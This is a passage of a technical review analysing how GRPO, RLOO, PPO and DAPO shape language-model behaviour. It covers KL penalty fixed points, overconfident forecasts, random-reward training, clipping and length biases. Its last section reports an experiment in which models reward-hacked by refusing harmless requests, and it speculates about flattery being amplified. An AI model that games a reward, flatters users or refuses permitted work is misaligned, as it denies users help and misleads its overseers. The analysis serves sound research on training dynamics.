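$Z$ doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

The target policy combines the reference model's probabilities with the reward, and β sets how much each counts. When β is 0.04 and one response scores 0.04 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is $e$ (about 2.7) times what it was under the reference model. This factor grows exponentially with the difference in reward, so a difference of 0.09 multiplies the ratio by about ten.

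Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward, as PPO, REINFORCE and RLOO normally do, gives an unbiased estimate of the penalty's gradient. These algorithms therefore do gradient ascent on $F$, apart from the biases that clipping and a low λ introduce. *SeRL* (2025) lists REINFORCE++ with RLOO as subtracting the log-ratio from the reward.

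### Where GRPO stops

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out the fixed point of GRPO in its original form:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1-x(y)},\qquad x(y)=\frac{\bar A(y)}{\beta}$$

Here $\bar A(y)$ is the average advantage of response $y$ when the policy generates the rest of the group. The policy appears on both sides of the equation because a response's advantage depends on the other responses in its group.

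The formula has $1/(1-x)$ where the usual target has an exponential, and $x$ contains a normalised advantage instead of a reward.

The $1/(1-x)$ comes from the KL penalty, the quantity $D=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi-\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)-1$ that GRPO puts in the loss. Although $D$ averages out to the intended KL divergence, the program differentiates it only for the responses it happens to have, and ignores the fact that changing the policy also changes which responses come up. The average gradient is then

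$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla D]=\sum_y\pi(y)\Big(1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y)=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

which is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, with the two models swapped. (Papers disagree about which direction to call "reverse".) The intended penalty is largest when the policy favours responses that the reference model would hardly ever give. The swapped one is largest when the policy abandons responses that the reference model gives often.

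At a fixed point, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. With the swapped penalty, $\bar A(y)+\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ therefore has the same value for every response. Advantages average to zero, so multiplying by $\pi(y)$ and summing over responses shows that this value is β. Rearranging gives Vojnovic and Yun's formula.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found the same swap independently. They call the penalty's restraining effect "completely incidental" because the two terms that keep the policy near the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ and $-1$, are there only to reduce noise in the estimate. If the loss uses the plain log-ratio without them, the penalty's average gradient is zero, so it doesn't restrain the policy at any value of β. In small simulations with a list of possible responses,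 Tang and Munos also confirmed that a policy trained with the swapped penalty settles at a fixed point different from $\pi^*$.

Normalisation causes the other difference. It removes the scale of the rewards, so $x$ depends on how a response ranks and how often its competitors appear, but not on how many points separate them. In a group of two, the higher-scoring response gets an advantage of +1 and the lower-scoring one gets −1, whether the gap is 0.001 or 1,000.

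### Two answers to one question

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A 10% of the time, and the reward model scores A 0.1 higher than B. Suppose also that β is 0.04, which is the value used in *DeepSeekMath* and was the default in a popular open-source training library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote.

The odds of A start at 1 to 9. The usual target multiplies them by $e^{0.1/0.04}=12.2$, which makes them 1.35 to 1, so the policy gives A with probability 0.575.

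For GRPO with groups of two, let $p$ be the probability of A. When the policy produces A, the other response is B with probability $1-p$, and then A's advantage is +1. Otherwise the two scores are equal and the advantage is 0. A's average advantage is therefore $1-p$, and the fixed point satisfies

$$p\Big(1-\frac{1-p}{0.04}\Big)=0.1$$

The solution is $p=0.964$. To check this, B comes up 3.6% of the time at that value, so $x$ is 0.036/0.04, or about 0.90, and $1/(1-x)$ is about 9.6. Multiplying 0.1 by 9.6 gives 0.96, which matches the solution. The calculation does not use the gap of 0.1. In very large groups, A's advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, and the fixed point is 0.999.

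| Reward gap between A and B | Usual target | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.964 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.575 | 0.964 | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 0.943 | 0.964 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.999 |

With groups of two, any reward gap has the same effect under GRPO as a gap of about 0.22 has under the usual target. GRPO therefore favors the better response more strongly than the usual target does when the gap is smaller than that, and less strongly when it is larger.

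GRPO's fixed point also barely depends on the probability the reference model gives A. Vojnovic and Yun prove that, with groups of two and a reward that always ranks A above B, the fixed point gives A a probability of at least $1-\beta$. If the reference model produced A once in a million attempts, GRPO's fixed point would still give A a probability of 0.96, while the usual target would give it about 0.00001. In practice, training could reinforce A only after sampling it, which might never happen.

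### Undoing the two changes

Vojnovic and Yun show that two corrections give GRPO the usual form of target. The first is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. The second is to multiply $D$ by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the old policy's before differentiating, which accounts for the change in sampling and corrects the direction of the penalty. The reward is still multiplied by $1-1/G$, where $G$ is the group size. This has the same effect as a slightly larger β, and using RLOO's advantages removes the factor.

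Their formulas also show what each change does alone. These are the probabilities of A when the gap is 0.1:

| Advantages | Intended penalty | GRPO's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unnormalised, as in RLOO | 0.575 | 0.661 |
| Normalised, groups of two | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| Normalised, very large groups | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Normalisation causes most of the change in the target. The swapped penalty alone moves the target from 0.575 to 0.661, and it leaves the policy sensitive to the gap: with a gap of 0.01, the probability of A would be 0.128. Once the advantages are normalised, the swapped penalty makes the policy less extreme, because it heavily penalises giving B almost no probability. Correcting the penalty but keeping the normalisation would therefore produce a more extreme policy than GRPO's.

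DeepSeek, the company that introduced GRPO, has since made both corrections. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) defines the advantage as the reward minus the group average, and weights the KL term by the probability ratio. DeepSeek says it changed the penalty for stability, because the old version gives very large weights to tokens that the policy makes much less likely than the reference model does. DeepSeek still calls the algorithm GRPO, though its target has changed.

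The form of the penalty has measurable effects on language models. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, once with the penalty in the reward and once with GRPO's version in the loss, using RLOO's baseline throughout. With β at 0.05, both models did better with the penalty in the reward. The relative improvement for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama it was 16% and 4%. This is evidence that the form of the penalty changes what a model can do, including on subjects outside its training. Shah and colleagues scored only correct answers, so their results provide little evidence about other traits.

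### Could a slight bias count as much as a strong preference?

Suppose a reward model gives 0.01 more to answers with bullet points, for no good reason, and the reference model uses them 10% of the time. By the formulas above, the usual target would use them 12.5% of the time and GRPO 96%, as often as if the reward model strongly preferred them. So a slight bias in a reward model could count as much under GRPO as a strong preference. This is an inference from the algebra. Vojnovic and Yun did not train a model to test it, and their calculation rests on several assumptions:

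- There is one prompt, and training can set the probability of each response freely. In a real network, changing one response changes many others, on this prompt and elsewhere.
- The reward for a response is always the same, with no noise.
- Clipping never takes effect.
- Training continues until the policy stops changing.

The analysis also treats a whole response as one choice. But GRPO applies its penalty token by token, and Tang and Munos show that the resulting gradient doesn't match that of any standard divergence between distributions over whole responses.

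The assumption about noise probably matters most here. An answer with bullet points and one without will also differ in accuracy, clarity and length, which affect their scores. If we treat these other differences as random, we can use Vojnovic and Yun's formula for groups of two, with β replaced by β/γ, where γ is the probability that A outscores B minus the probability that B outscores A. Suppose the other differences give each score a standard deviation of 0.1. If bullet points add 0.01 to an answer's score, the answer with them wins 53% of comparisons, and GRPO's fixed point for bullet points falls from 0.96 to 0.45. If they add 0.1, it wins 76% and the fixed point is 0.93.

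So the effect of a bias under GRPO depends on its size relative to the spread of scores in the group. The danger is greatest when the responses are otherwise about equally good, as they might be late in training or on easy prompts. Even with the added variation, 0.45 is well above the usual target's 0.125.

### Training without a penalty

Without a KL penalty, most of this difference disappears. Five of the ten GRPO versions and related methods compared in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026), including DAPO, GSPO and CISPO, have no such penalty. The best policy without it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, and GRPO moves toward that same policy on a single prompt with noiseless rewards. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that, as groups grow, GRPO's update points in the same direction as the ordinary policy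 gradient and differs only in size, which can be offset by adjusting the learning rate.

With many prompts, the lengths matter, because each prompt has its own standard deviation. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, identify the objective that results when rewards are 0 or 1. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct answer to a given prompt. REINFORCE maximises the average of $p$ over prompts. GRPO, in the limit of large groups, maximises the average of

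$$h(p)=2\arcsin\sqrt p,\qquad h'(p)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The slope $h'$ is a prompt's weight relative to its weight under REINFORCE. It is 2 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 10 when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time.

An update that raises the success rate on one problem from 1% to 2% and lowers it on another from 50% to 49% leaves REINFORCE's objective unchanged, because the average is the same. On GRPO's scale the gain is 0.083 and the loss is 0.020, so the update improves GRPO's objective. GRPO's objective would also improve if the second problem fell from 50% to 49% while another rose from 98% to 99%.

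Davis and Recht don't think this makes either algorithm better. If the network is flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly, the best policy has $p=1$ everywhere, and maximizing any increasing function of $p$ leads to it. They compare choosing between REINFORCE and GRPO to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which usually give similar results. The function affects the outcome only when the network is too limited to do well on every prompt or when training stops early. Both conditions seem common in practice, so prompt weighting could affect which skills a model ends up with. Its effect on a model's character is less obvious, unless a trait helps mainly on very hard or very easy prompts.

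The effect also depends on group size. According to Davis and Recht's exact formula, a problem with a 1% success rate gets about 1.4 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate when there are eight responses per prompt, and five times the weight in the large-group limit. A group whose responses all get the same reward produces no update, so on hard problems the learning signal comes from the few groups that contain both successes and failures, as *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. At a 1% success rate, 8% of groups of eight are mixed in this way. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds that the estimated advantages in these mixed groups are also biased, by an amount that depends on the prompt's difficulty.

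### How far GRPO amplifies success

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies GRPO with 0/1 rewards and a KL penalty. The analysis uses the intended penalty instead of the swapped one, and so isolates the effect of normalisation. It assumes that each round of training finds the best policy for the advantages computed from the previous round. The success probability $p_n$ after round $n$ then satisfies

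$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's success probability and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The exponential is greater than one, so every fixed point has a higher success probability than the reference model. Mroueh calls this success amplification. The usual target also amplifies success, by multiplying the same odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. GRPO amplifies it more because the square root is at most about one half, which makes the exponent at least about $2/\beta$, as though the penalty had no more than half its stated weight. As the policy approaches certainty, the square root shrinks and the penalty has even less effect.

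When β is 1, which is far higher than is typical, and the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, the usual target has a success rate of 23%. Mroueh's recursion gives 76% after one round and 53% after two, then settles at 45%. It overshoots because the rewards of a policy that rarely succeeds have a small standard deviation, which makes the first update very strong. The starting point also matters, because a success rate of essentially 100% is another fixed point for the same β, but a policy that starts at 10% doesn't reach it.

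Mroueh tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, with β at 0.1 and 16 responses per problem. The average success rate on the 1,319 test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. Success rates on individual problems moved towards their predicted fixed points and then levelled off. Problems the model had never solved remained unsolved.

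These results match the direction of change that the theory predicts, but they also show that a real run can stop far from its fixed point. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of success by at least several hundred million, so the success rate should have ended near 100% on almost every problem that the reference model could occasionally solve. The test problems weren't in the training data, which explains some of the shortfall. Still, two algorithms with very different fixed points could produce similar models if both runs stopped this early.

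### Overconfidence about chance outcomes

Normalisation can also lead to a policy with lower expected reward when the outcome being predicted is partly random, even if prompts don't compete with each other.

Suppose it rains on 70% of days like tomorrow, and a model must state the probability of rain. Afterwards it receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Forecasters have long used this score because an honest forecast has the highest average. Compare an honest forecast of 70% with an overconfident 99%:

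| Outcome | Score for 70% | Score for 99% | Advantage of 99% over 70% | After normalising a group of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (70% of the time) | −0.36 | −0.01 | +0.35 | 99% gets +1, 70% gets −1 |
| No rain (30% of the time) | −1.20 | −4.61 | −3.40 | 99% gets −1, 70% gets +1 |
| Average advantage of 99% over 70% | | | −0.78 | 99% averages +0.4, 70% averages −0.4 |

The overconfident forecast usually scores slightly better than the other forecast, but sometimes scores much worse. All responses in a group are scored against the same weather, so dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the small gains count as much as the large losses. Because the gains are more frequent, GRPO reinforces the overconfident forecast even though its average score is worse.

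Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this behaviour in experiments. They first trained a toy model that chose one of 99 tokens, standing for probabilities from 1% to 99%. The 10,000 training questions were divided into 20 categories, and each category had its own true rate of "yes" answers. Under GRPO, the model learned to answer 1% in every category with a true rate below one half and 99% in every category above it. Under PPO, RLOO and GRPO without normalisation, it learned approximately the true rates.

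They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real biological experiments. The model read a gene's name and a description of a pattern of gene activity, and estimated the probability that suppressing the gene would strongly affect the pattern. All four algorithms used the same reward, data and starting model, with four responses per question and eight updates per batch.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, toy task | Calibration error, gene task | Accuracy, gene task |
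|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without normalisation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. GRPO's error of 0.292 means that this gap averaged about 29 percentage points. Accuracy, which depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 50%, was almost the same for all four, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

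Removing normalisation from GRPO made the difference disappear, which helps isolate the cause. Bereket and Leskovec also varied clipping on the toy task, from none to a limit tight enough to apply very often, and GRPO's error stayed at 0.239. PPO's critic and RLOO's baseline can't explain the difference either, because GRPO without normalisation has neither and did just as well.

The effect is self-reinforcing. When a policy spreads its forecasts evenly, the normalised advantages are close to the true ones. As it settles near an honest forecast of 70%, scores vary more within groups where the event doesn't happen than within groups where it does. Normalisation then shrinks the penalty for overconfidence, so the forecasts become more extreme and the imbalance grows.

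The size of the effect in practice would depend on when training stops. In the gene experiment, GRPO's score on held-out data began to fall early, and a developer watching it might have stopped there. Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see where GRPO would end up, and compared all four models after the same number of steps. They trained only with the logarithmic score, but they calculated that the squared error, another common score, leads to the same bias towards overconfident forecasts.

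## Can an algorithm push a model in directions the reward does not specify?

GRPO's forecasts were overconfident because normalisation distorted an informative reward. Researchers can isolate the algorithm's own effect by scoring each response with a coin flip, so that the reward carries no information.

### Training on coin flips

Suppose a program gives every response a reward of 1 or 0 at random, without reading it. All policies then have the same expected reward, so there is nothing to improve. The algebra agrees. A response's advantage $A$ no longer depends on the response, and the average update splits into two factors:

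$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

Subtracting the group average makes the first factor zero, and the second is zero because probabilities sum to one. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change this result, because the spread of the coin flips doesn't depend on the responses either.

A single run can still drift, because each batch causes random shifts in the policy. But over many runs with different random seeds, these shifts should roughly cancel. If the models keep changing in the same direction, something in the algorithm is probably causing it.

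Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Spurious Rewards*, using GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised for mathematics. The model wrote 16 responses to each problem, each with a 50% chance of a reward, and training used no KL penalty. The researchers also tried other flawed rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems.

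| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards that equaled 1 with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 also produced gains of 15 to 20 points, at different speeds. When the reward was always 0, the model didn't change.

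Most other models did not benefit. Shao and colleagues trained ten in all, and the Llama and OLMo models generally stayed flat or got worse under random and incorrect rewards. The difference seems to come from the Qwen mathematics models' tendency to write Python code in their answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%. Forcing the untrained model to begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points, while the same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

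Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, so they deleted it from the loss in some runs. In others they changed the batch sizes so that each batch of responses gave only one update and clipping never took effect. Accuracy rose consistently across seeds with clipping, but not reliably without it. However, the runs with altered batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, so their accuracy may have stayed flat for lack of training. The runs with clipping deleted from the loss are a fairer comparison, and their results varied widely, with some reaching high accuracy.

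### How clipping can favour what was already likely

Clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, but Shao and colleagues made eight updates per batch, and clipping can affect the later ones because the policy has changed by then.

Suppose a token had a probability of 2% when the policy generated it, and earlier updates have since raised it to 3%. The ratio of new to old probability is 1.5, above the limit of 1.2. Clipping removes the upward push if the coin flip gives the response a positive advantage, but leaves the downward push at full strength if the advantage is negative, so the average push is downward. If the probability had instead fallen to 1%, clipping would remove the downward pushes and leave the upward ones. Under random rewards, clipping therefore tends to pull a token's probability back towards its old value whenever the ratio leaves the permitted range.

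The clipping range is wider for likely tokens. It runs from 1.6% to 2.4% for a token with a probability of 2%, and from 68% to 102% for a token at 85%. Since a probability can't exceed 100%, clipping never directly lowers the likely token's probability, but it does push it back up when it falls below 68%. Shao and colleagues conclude that the model concentrates on what it already tends to write.

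This leaves out the other tokens, which have their own clipping limits. When a token rises from 85% to 95%, the others fall to a third of their old probability, and clipping pushes them back up. A small calculation shows which effect is larger. It uses a policy with two responses, at 85% and 15%, and one parameter that sets the odds between them. Advantages are equally likely to be +1 or −1, and random updates have just tripled the odds of the likely response or cut them to a third.

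| Random drift | New probability of the likely response | Its ratio | Its rival's ratio | Average push on the likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds tripled | 94% | 1.11 | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| Odds cut to a third | 65% | 0.77 | 2.31 | +0.23 |

Clipping resists both changes, but resists the fall almost nine times as strongly. Over many batches, this imbalance would favour the response that was likely at the start.

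Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, show mathematically that with random rewards, the upper limit concentrates the policy on fewer tokens and the lower limit spreads it out. This happens because pretrained models put most of their probability on a few tokens at each step, and it may not hold for other policies. Developers can set the two limits separately, so they have some control over the bias.

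### The same test with other algorithms

If clipping is responsible, algorithms without it should show no change. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO with two algorithms that don't clip, RLOO and REBEL, on the MATH dataset, again using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. REBEL uses regression to adjust the policy until the change in the relative log-probability of two responses matches the difference in their rewards.

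With random rewards, RLOO and REBEL barely changed accuracy, while PPO and GRPO changed it considerably. GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another. RLOO and REBEL raised accuracy only when the rewards were correct.

Opposite results from two seeds are weak evidence of a consistent bias, since a policy drifting at random could produce the same pattern. They do suggest that GRPO moves a model further than RLOO does when there is nothing to learn. Oertell and colleagues attribute the effect to shortcuts such as clipping and normalisation. Normalisation alone can't cause a bias here, because the average update is zero with or without it. In PPO, errors in the critic can also bias the updates when λ is below 1.

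Oertell and colleagues also tested the algorithms without a language model. They used a two-armed bandit, a standard test problem in which a policy repeatedly chooses between two options with random payoffs, and gave both options the same average payoff. REINFORCE did not favour either option. GRPO shifted the policy towards whichever option it already chose more often at the start, as the calculation above would predict. This is the clearest evidence for a bias in the algorithm, because this policy has no mathematical training, memorised answers or habit of writing code. It doesn't show how large the bias is in a language model.

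### Memorised problems and low starting scores

Part of the 21-point gain may come from how researchers measured the starting score. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was very sensitive to its prompt. When they added a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text, the untrained model scored 68.8%, nearly as high as it did after training on coin flips. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that much of the apparent gain returned the model to the score it already had without the chat template, the fixed wrapper around a user's message. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also questioned the starting scores in several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*. Reports of the same project also gave different gains. Lambert, a member of the team, put the gain at 15.8 points in the Interconnects article *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually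 works with Qwen 2.5*.

A more serious objection is that the model had already seen the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model did so for any problem in LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark.

Wu and colleagues then generated fresh arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on them. Random rewards brought at most small, unstable gains on problems with five steps, and these faded on problems with ten. Shao and colleagues found that the gains from flawed rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the release of their models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traced the gains from such rewards to layers that switch the model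 from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

These results undermine the idea that random rewards teach mathematics. Shao and colleagues accepted this in their February 2026 revision, writing that such gains need not reflect real capability. But the results are compatible with a bias in the algorithm. Wu and colleagues accept the clipping argument and propose that clipping strengthened the habit of recall rather than of writing code. For a question about values, it matters less whether the model improved at mathematics than whether its behaviour changed without any reward for changing.

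### Is clipping really the cause?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that clipping does not explain why random rewards can improve a model. They repeated the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. The model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Random rewards also helped a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training broke down around step 150.

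These runs are hard to reconcile with the claim that clipping is necessary for the gains. Chen and colleagues' theoretical argument is less convincing. They calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But with random rewards, the unclipped part is as likely to point one way as the other, so it tends to cancel over time. The correction could still matter, despite being much smaller, if it kept the same direction.

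Their explanation is that strong models lose less when rewards are random. Suppose 12 of 16 responses are correct. With accurate rewards, the mean-centred rewards of the correct responses add up to 3. Random rewards reduce that total to zero on average, a loss of 3. When 8 of the 16 are correct, the total is 4 and the average loss is 4. The stronger model loses less only because its total was smaller to begin with. This may explain why its accuracy fluctuates less during training, but it doesn't explain why accuracy should rise.

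Chen and colleagues agree that clipping changes the policy. In their experiments, the model's responses became more predictable with clipping and less predictable without it, although accuracy could improve in either case. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether greater predictability caused the higher scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, notes that the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and describes the question as open.

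### A preference for certain lengths

Another bias comes from GRPO's division by response length, which gives each token in a short response more weight in the update. This favours short correct answers over long ones and penalises long wrong answers less than short ones. By this reasoning, a model could become terse on problems it usually solves and long-winded on problems it usually fails, even though the reward does not depend on length.

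Fontana and colleagues show that the weighting also affects words that have nothing to do with success. Suppose four responses begin with the same sentence. Two are correct and 50 tokens long, and two are wrong and 200 tokens long, with advantages of +1 and −1. The opening sentence appears equally often in right and wrong answers, so the pushes on it ought to cancel. After division by length, each of its tokens gets a total push of

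$$\frac{2}{50}-\frac{2}{200}=+0.03$$

and the opening becomes more probable. If the correct answers had been the long ones, it would have become less probable. A stock phrase at the start of a response could therefore spread or disappear according to the lengths of the answers that follow it.

This length bias distorts a real reward signal but, unlike the clipping bias, vanishes with random rewards, because they don't favour short answers over long ones. Algorithms that sum over tokens don't have it, and neither does Dr. GRPO.

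### What the optimiser adds

None of these formulas includes the optimiser, which in most GRPO runs is AdamW. Leaving out a small term that shrinks the parameters, its update is

$$\Delta\theta=\xi\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\xi$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ a running average of recent gradients, $\hat v$ a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

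AdamW cancels a tenfold increase in every reward because $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ both become ten times larger. Fontana and colleagues prove that the increase leaves the whole course of training unchanged if there is no KL penalty and $\epsilon$ is negligible. PyTorch's default for $\epsilon$ is 10⁻⁸, but some reinforcement learning programs use 10⁻⁵, which can be too large to neglect when gradients are small. Papers often don't report the value.

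The cancellation covers only a uniform change of scale, so it doesn't undo GRPO's normalisation. But it may help explain one of the odder results with random rewards. When each response had a 0.001 chance of a reward, only about 1.6% of groups contained any reward, or roughly one group in each batch of 64 prompts. The other groups produced no gradient. AdamW would have enlarged the steps to compensate for the weak average signal, so the policy could still move a long way on very little information.

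AdamW also weakens clipping. Once a token passes the limit, clipping sets its gradient to zero, but $\hat m$ still contains the gradients from earlier updates, so the parameters keep moving in the same direction. With the usual setting, $\hat m$ keeps 90% of its value at each update. If a steady gradient vanished after the first of eight updates, the remaining seven would move the parameters by the equivalent of nearly five more full steps. Fontana and colleagues point out that clipping can't correct this, because it only removes gradients and doesn't add opposing ones. The drift can continue until the policy generates new responses.

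The proof covers a simplified case. In a real batch, gradients from other tokens may oppose the drift. Momentum carries the policy further in whatever direction recent updates took, rather than towards any particular behaviour. PPO should have the same problem when it makes several updates per batch with a momentum-based optimiser.

### Stronger habits, not new aims

Rewards assigned by coin flip contain no information about any goal, so training on them can't teach a model to pursue one. It can make an existing habit more common, and the clipping bias doesn't depend on whether the habit is useful. Writing code happened to help Qwen2.5-Math-7B. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers before training, but its answers were right 21% of the time with code and 40% without, so strengthening the habit in that model would make it less accurate.

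The same could be true of traits closer to what people mean by values. If a model already flatters its users in most conversations and the reward does not depend on flattery, clipping might make the flattery more frequent. A bad behaviour that appears in 1% of responses would be more likely to become rarer. None of these studies measured such traits, so the prediction rests on the mechanism alone. Clipping's effect differs from that of GRPO's altered fixed point, which can exaggerate a slight preference in the reward but requires one to begin with.

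An informative reward can override the bias. When Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for correct answers, its use of code rose sharply at first, then declined as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. The bias is therefore most likely to last in behaviour that doesn't affect the reward, such as tone or the choice between two equally good methods. The bias also requires several updates per batch, which the original GRPO run didn't use.

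## Do some algorithms exploit a flawed reward more than others?

In one direct comparison, RLOO exploited a flawed reward much more than GRPO did. But the models in that experiment could learn almost nothing from the reward except the exploit, so an algorithm that simply learned faster would have looked more prone to exploiting it.

A flaw in a reward often does no harm at first. *Correlated Proxies* describes reward hacking as the point at which a proxy reward that tracks true quality on the reference model's responses stops tracking it under optimisation. An algorithm could therefore cause more hacking by moving the policy further from the reference model, where the reward is less reliable. It could also cause more hacking over the same distance by moving the policy towards responses that exploit the reward's flaws instead of towards better answers. A developer can fix the first problem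 by stopping training earlier, but not the second.

### A reward for refusing everything

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL, a family of open models that answer questions about images. Some of the questions were harmless, and others were requests that a model should refuse. To compare algorithms, they used a reward that scored responses to both kinds of question in the same way. It gave +5 for an exact copy of one stock refusal, +1 for any other response containing typical refusal words, and −1 for everything else. Responses longer than 15 words also lost half a point for every five extra words. A model therefore scores highest by answering every question with the stock refusal.

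Researchers used GRPO, RLOO and DAPO to train models with two, four and eight billion parameters on 500 questions. A much larger model then judged their responses to 500 test questions. It counted refusing a harmless request, for example, as reward hacking, but it did not count appropriate refusals.

GRPO's hacking rate was between 48% and 53% at all three model sizes, and RLOO's was 67–68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% in the smallest model to 48.5% in the middle one and 45.5% in the largest. Yao and colleagues conclude that GRPO is the safest choice when a reward may be unreliable, and that developers should avoid RLOO. They suggest that GRPO's normalisation dilutes extreme rewards, which slows the exploit, while RLOO passes the full reward to the policy. They attribute DAPO's improvement to its separate upper and lower clipping limits, which they think let larger models preserve diversity.

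The gap between GRPO and RLOO is too large to come from the chance selection of test questions, which with 500 questions would rarely shift a rate by more than about four points. But the paper doesn't report error bars or how many times each model was trained, so we can't tell how much the rates would vary between training runs.

### Faster learning or more cheating?

All three algorithms lead toward almost the same policy in this test. The stock refusal scores at least four points more than any other response, and with β at 0.04, that gap outweighs the KL penalty under both the usual target and GRPO's. If training had gone on long enough, each algorithm should have produced a model that refused nearly everything.

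Training stopped after two passes through the 500 questions. In the smallest model, RLOO's reward rose fastest, followed by DAPO's and then GRPO's. RLOO and DAPO had hacking rates of about 67%, compared with about 50% for GRPO. RLOO and DAPO may have reached a ceiling. A model that refuses everything isn't counted as hacking when it refuses dangerous requests, so if about two-thirds of the test questions were harmless, its hacking rate would be about 67%. That would explain why RLOO's rate was nearly the same at every model size.

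Comparing the algorithms at equal proxy reward wouldn't help here. The reward depends on little besides refusal, so two models with the same average reward would have to refuse about equally often. A reward that also increased with answer quality would be more revealing, because a model could then get the same score either by answering well or by exploiting the reward for refusals.

Dilution is still a plausible explanation for speed. For example, one group of eight responses might contain a single stock refusal and seven short answers. Another group of eight might contain no refusals, and its only difference in reward might come from one 20-word answer.

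| Group | Response | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stock refusal (+5), seven short answers (−1) | the refusal | 6 | 2.65 |
| | each short answer | −0.86 | −0.38 |
| One 20-word answer (−1.5), seven short answers (−1) | the longer answer | −0.5 | −2.65 |
| | each short answer | 0.07 | 0.38 |

RLOO's push on the refusal is twelve times as large as its push against the longer answer, while GRPO's two pushes are the same size. Early in training, when few groups contain the refusal, small differences in length therefore account for much more of each update under GRPO than under RLOO.

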